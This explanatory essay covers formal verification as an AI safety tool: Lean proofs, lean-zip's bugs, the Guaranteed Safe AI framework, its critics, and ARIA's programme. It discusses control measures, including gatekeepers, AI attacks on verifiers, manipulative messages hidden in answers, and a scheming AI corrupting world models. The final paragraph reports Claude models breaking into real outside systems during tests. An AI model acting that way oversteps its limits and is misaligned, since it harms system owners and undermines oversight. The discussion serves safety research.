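Formalization also exposes bad statements that people have overlooked. Harmonic ran its system on a few chapters of the Lean version of Tao's real analysis textbook. According to *Aristotle*, four of the exercises were false as written, and the system found a counterexample to each. It proved all the other exercises it was given, and two of those proofs showed that an assumption was unnecessary.

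One of the false exercises had a single wrong symbol. It concerned the straight line that best approximates a function f near a point x₀, and it required the gap between f(x) and the line to be less than ε|x − x₀|. This fails when x equals x₀, because both quantities are 0, so the condition should have been "at most" instead of "less than". Two others failed in special cases, one when a denominator was zero and the other for the empty set. The fourth was to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set consisting of 3 and the numbers between 1 and 2, although it is one.

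All four mistakes made an exercise false, so a prover would either get stuck or find a counterexample, and someone would notice. The mistake in the twin prime example made the statement easier to prove, and so did the missing hypothesis in Erdős Problem 124. When that happens, the prover succeeds and nothing seems wrong. Formalization is therefore much better at exposing statements that claim too much than statements that claim too little. One warning sign that a statement claims too little is a surprisingly short proof. Kevin Buzzard remarked on how short the Problem 124 solution was, and had already asked for an expert to confirm the statement before anyone got excited.

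### From theorems to specifications

In software, the formal statement is a specification of what a program must do. A program can meet an incomplete specification and still be useless or harmful. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes everything and returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

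Scalable formal oversight, a term coined by Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono, applies the method of machine-checked mathematics to AI-written software. People write or review a specification, and an untrusted AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so people do not have to read the program or the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes this as having the human check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

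*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* gives two main reasons to prefer this approach to others in AI safety. The first is that it works the same way whatever model wrote the code. The second is that, where people can express the safety criteria formally, its reliability depends on the formal method rather than on a statistical estimate of the model's behavior.

Proving properties of software now takes much less work. The team behind seL4, a verified operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a programmer writing part of a decompressor in Lean and asking language models to prove four properties of its decoding table, such as that every step leads to a valid entry. Several models could do it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although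 they had to change some of the code first.

If proofs become easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the main work. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that writing a specification is still easier than writing the optimized program. He suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, using it as the specification, and having the AI prove that a fast version always gives the same results. This works well for calculations but helps less when people disagree about what a correct result is. De Moura accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic.

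*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* acknowledges flaws in its approach. Code that satisfies every stated requirement may still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to specify, or nobody can. For instance, it could contain text that manipulates its readers. The AI might also attack the verifier, as with the soundness bugs of 2026. Formal methods may not apply to the many tasks that have nothing to do with code. The post calls specification "exceedingly difficult, even for experts", and says the programme is unlikely to work without better specification tools.

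A commenter replied that better tools would only move the problem, because a checker can verify that a program meets its specification but not that the specification captures what matters in the world. The author agreed. Miranda is more optimistic and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be expressed mathematically. That doesn't answer the objection, because someone would still have to write the definition and know it was right.

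Another commenter was concerned that research that helps AI write verified code could also make a misaligned AI more capable. The author shared the concern but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and wanted formal methods to be ready by then. This argument for hurrying depends on a forecast that the author admits could be "disastrously wrong".

### The test of lean-zip

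For example, Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, into a Lean program called lean-zip with minimal human guidance. Claude then proved that if you compress data and decompress the result, you get the original data back. The first version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit Claude chose to make the proof easier. By June 2026, a Lean presentation showed a version in which the user sets the limit.

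The theorem about lean-zip covers less than de Moura's summary suggests. In his March 2026 talk *Lean*, he described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." A program that left the data unchanged both when compressing and when decompressing would also satisfy the theorem. Some of the evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib came from ordinary testing with zlib's existing test suite, which the code passed.

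In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, a program verified in Lean, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early. Claude then used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. After more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

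The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime could then reserve 23 bytes and try to read an enormous amount of data into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

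The second was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A tiny archive with a stated file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

Readers on Hacker News objected to the post's title because the proofs had held and both bugs were in unverified code. Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program, and that the proofs won't console someone whose money is stolen through a bug in the runtime. Both points are fair. It is impressive that lean-zip's own code had no memory errors, given how often they have turned up in C compression libraries, but "verified" described only part of the program.

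More proofs would help with the archive reader only if someone first wrote the right requirement. The compression theorem describes what the functions return and does not limit how much memory they use. To rule out the crash, someone would have had to specify that the program must not reserve memory based on information in a file it has not checked.

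## Guaranteed safe AI and the limits of proof outside mathematics

A program like lean-zip is already a formal object, so a proof can be about the program itself. Because a power grid is not a formal object, someone must describe it mathematically before anyone can prove that an AI running it will not cause a blackout. The proof is then about that description, which must include how demand varies, how equipment fails and what the AI's commands do.

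Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for giving powerful AI systems safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, think that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss the failures that matter. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

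### The framework

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or it can return a set of possible distributions if the probabilities are unknown. The safety specification turns a requirement, such as "nobody gets hurt", into a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of AI system and world model. The verifier calculates that number or a bound on it, ideally with a proof that others can check.

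Write π for the AI's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and m for the world model. The guarantee then has the form

```
P(harm | π, m) ≤ p
```

where p is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example with p set at one in 10,000. The harm in his formula is that someone gets hurt who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also means that the formula sets no limit on accidents the AI could have prevented and didn't.

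A gatekeeper enforces the guarantee. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, describes it as a barrier between a powerful AI and whatever the AI might affect. The AI can do any computation, but it must submit each proposed solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. In Dalrymple's version, the main check comes earlier, when the gatekeeper certifies a whole controller, for example for a power grid, before anyone switches it on. Both versions divide the work as comparator does.

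Dalrymple and his co-authors rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verification ranges from improvised tests to a sound bound, a figure that the probability of failure in the model cannot exceed.

### What the bound is worth

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof places no limit on harm in that case, so the worst possibility is that harm is certain:

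```
P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01
```

The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the one-in-a-million bound in the proof. Improving the proof's bound to one in a billion would still leave the overall bound at about 1%, whereas halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to about 0.5%.

Harm may be unlikely even when the model is wrong. If the chance of harm in that case were one in a thousand, the total would fall to about 11 in a million. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would need evidence from outside the proof, such as tests or years of experience with similar machines.

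Dalrymple and colleagues do a related calculation in a footnote. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. This decline is one reason to certify a system for a short period and then verify it again. They also recommend monitoring the system as it runs, with a trustworthy backup that takes over if observations contradict the model.

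### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious obstacle, because strong guarantees for even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialized labour. Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed training an AI only on mathematics and computer science to do this work. General-purpose models have since learned much of the skill it requires. Since the Fermat proof, length is no longer a good reason to give up on a safety proof.

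Describing the world is still hard because no program can check a description of it the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. For example, no program can compare a model of a power grid with the power grid itself. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why more formal work cannot fully solve this. To prove that a model is adequate, you need a formal description of the world to compare it with, and that description is another model. Formal work can expose hidden assumptions and narrow the gap between the model and the world, but it cannot certify that the gap is closed unless people explicitly limit what they want and which part of the world counts. A model that is adequate today can also become inadequate when the world changes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but calls world models with formal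 guarantees "challenging to construct".

Harm is also hard to define. As a starting point, Dalrymple and his co-authors give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and every situation a default utility. An action causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a drug leaves a patient at 0.5, and without it the patient would have been at 0.6. The drug harmed the patient if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. Someone has to choose the default and the utility of every outcome, and the proof checker doesn't verify that those choices are right. A simpler proxy for harm may be easier to measure, but a capable AI that optimizes for it may find ways to satisfy it while still hurting people.

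### Missing precedents

Andrew Dickson objects that nobody has produced this kind of guarantee for any machine in the physical world. The closest precedent he cites is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software would not fail because of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a faulty transistor would crash the computer. Today's drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash either. Such proofs would be very valuable, so Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are impractical.

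In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts that the absence is some evidence of difficulty, but argues that conditions are changing. He expects AI to create much stronger attackers, which makes proof more necessary, and also to make proofs easier to produce. He argues that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they do not have to verify every existing one. He adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter and engineers have reliable models based on them.

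The seL4 project showed that verifying software is expensive, which is a good explanation for why so little software is verified. Cost doesn't explain as well why no one has proved that a spacecraft will land safely on Mars, because that proof would also require a trustworthy model of the Martian atmosphere and of every component that might break.

Nora Ammann, who also worked on the framework, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson had described the advocates as wanting failure rates of 0%. Ammann thinks this is a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can also establish a failure rate of at most 1%. She also describes a design that needs guarantees only over short periods, with an advanced controller and a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier has to show only that the cautious controller could still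 recover the situation a step or two from now, not that the advanced one is always safe. The cautious controller takes over if it is about to lose that ability.

For a drone, the cautious controller might just land. This seems practical, and engineers already prove that some controllers keep the drone within a safe region. But those proofs also depend on a model. If the model leaves out ice on the propellers, the controller may be unable to land the drone.

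### DNA synthesis

The argument over DNA synthesis machines shows how much a safety proof depends on its specification. These machines make DNA to order and could help someone build a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines with proofs of safety, which critics took to mean that the machine would prove each sequence harmless. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a virus inside a whole human body, possibly over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, said in a talk that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

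Ammann and Omohundro defend different, easier specifications. Ammann suggests asking only whether a virus can get into human cells. A program would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. It covers only infection, whereas the DNA specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes toxic chemicals. Ammann acknowledges that the wider biodefence system she proposes to build on this test is beyond current capabilities.

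Omohundro would have a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. The gatekeeper would then need to prove only that the machine makes no other sequences. This looks achievable because the proof leaves out nearly all the biology. Whether the permitted sequences are safe would still depend on the board's judgment.

Dickson also asks how a buyer of such a machine can know that the proof describes the machine in front of them and not a different one with a hidden backdoor. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which makes the hardware part of the trusted base.

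### Whether AI can help with the modelling

Dickson granted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with modelling and specification, at least until it was far beyond human ability, which he thought would be too late. Ammann replied that AI could soon draft models for experts to review and could look for cases where a specification gives a surprising result. She would not automate the work completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model the guarantee depends on.

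AI has since made enormous progress on proofs, but this is little evidence about who is right about modelling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Finding a Lean proof is about as verifiable as a task can be. Working out what a model of the world has left out is open-ended, and an AI that does it badly may get no error message.

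### Moving the problem

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that the guaranteed safe AI framework doesn't solve the safety problem and has "just moved it around a bit". Developers must show that the world model matches the world closely enough, instead of showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why they expect it to happen or not. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, and says he likes formal verification. He also attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, and was offered co-authorship.

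Ammann's main reply is that the model can be a sound overapproximation instead of an exact description, which means it includes everything the real system might do and some things it would never do. For example, a model can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. If the AI is safe in every case the model includes, it is safe in the real one. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down, so others can challenge them.

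In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. A model can also allow too much. If a model of a power grid lets every line fail at once, no controller is safe in it, so there is no safety proof to find. He also called the whole programme vaporware, although he said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework had been published less than a year earlier.

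He is less convincing when he says that monitoring a system would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is a way to check that. His complaint about scope is stronger. He says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when they discuss why guarantees are needed. Ammann herself considers the framework unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, yet one of the dangers she wants it to contain is an AI that can exploit human psychology.

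To address that danger, she proposes requiring the AI to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, so it couldn't hide a manipulative message in its choice of answer. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this condition. The fraction is probably small, since there are many acceptable ways to write a report or design a bridge. Ammann suggests a weaker version that limits the AI's freedom to choose among answers.

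### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the framework since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that an AI with proven safety bounds could outperform existing methods at a task such as balancing an electricity grid. More ambitiously, he hoped for an international consensus to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. He thought countries might agree to this if reaching that point took less than 15 years and the systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

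The programme also planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the work, but Dalrymple stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the newest general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help.

Ammann has since become the programme's director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. She considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

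Some of the new work concerns systems for which an ordinary proof may not be feasible, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. One alternative is to train a second network to act as a certificate. The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting point, the system is stable. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so an untrusted AI can search for one.

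The first application is cybersecurity. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Verifying a firewall is much closer to mathematics than verifying a system that runs the grid, because a firewall deals mostly with digital messages. Its world model can therefore be small, and people can write down most of what it must do.

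The revised plan fits what Dickson expected, since AI took over the proving sooner than the modelling. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions, and part of the money is for helping people review these. She also lists the future steerability of frontier models as an open question, because what the programme can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The original attraction was that a proof checker makes the AI's reliability unimportant. This is still true for the proofs, but reliability matters when AI helps with the specifications and assumptions behind them.

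### Limited outputs and conduct elsewhere

Harmonic currently relies on constraining its system's outputs, which is simpler than using a gatekeeper. The system, Aristotle, produces Lean files and cannot, for example, send requests to someone's email account. Vlad Tenev said on The Cognitive Revolution that because of this constraint, the company was not very worried about safety yet. He expects the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, and said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connects the model to the outside world.

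This is a reasonable position for a system that only writes proofs, if people compile them in a sandbox. But such limits may not last. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best action and passes the answer straight to a robot. Omohundro agrees that this is easy, and concludes that society needs gatekeepers around its infrastructure before powerful AI becomes widely available.

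A model's record of valid proofs is a poor guide to what it will do once it can act in the world. In Lean, the model can try thousands of bad ideas without harming anyone. Training on proofs rewards persistence and gives the model no practice at noticing that an action would hurt somebody or that it lacks permission. In September 2026, the same month it announced the Fermat proof, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.
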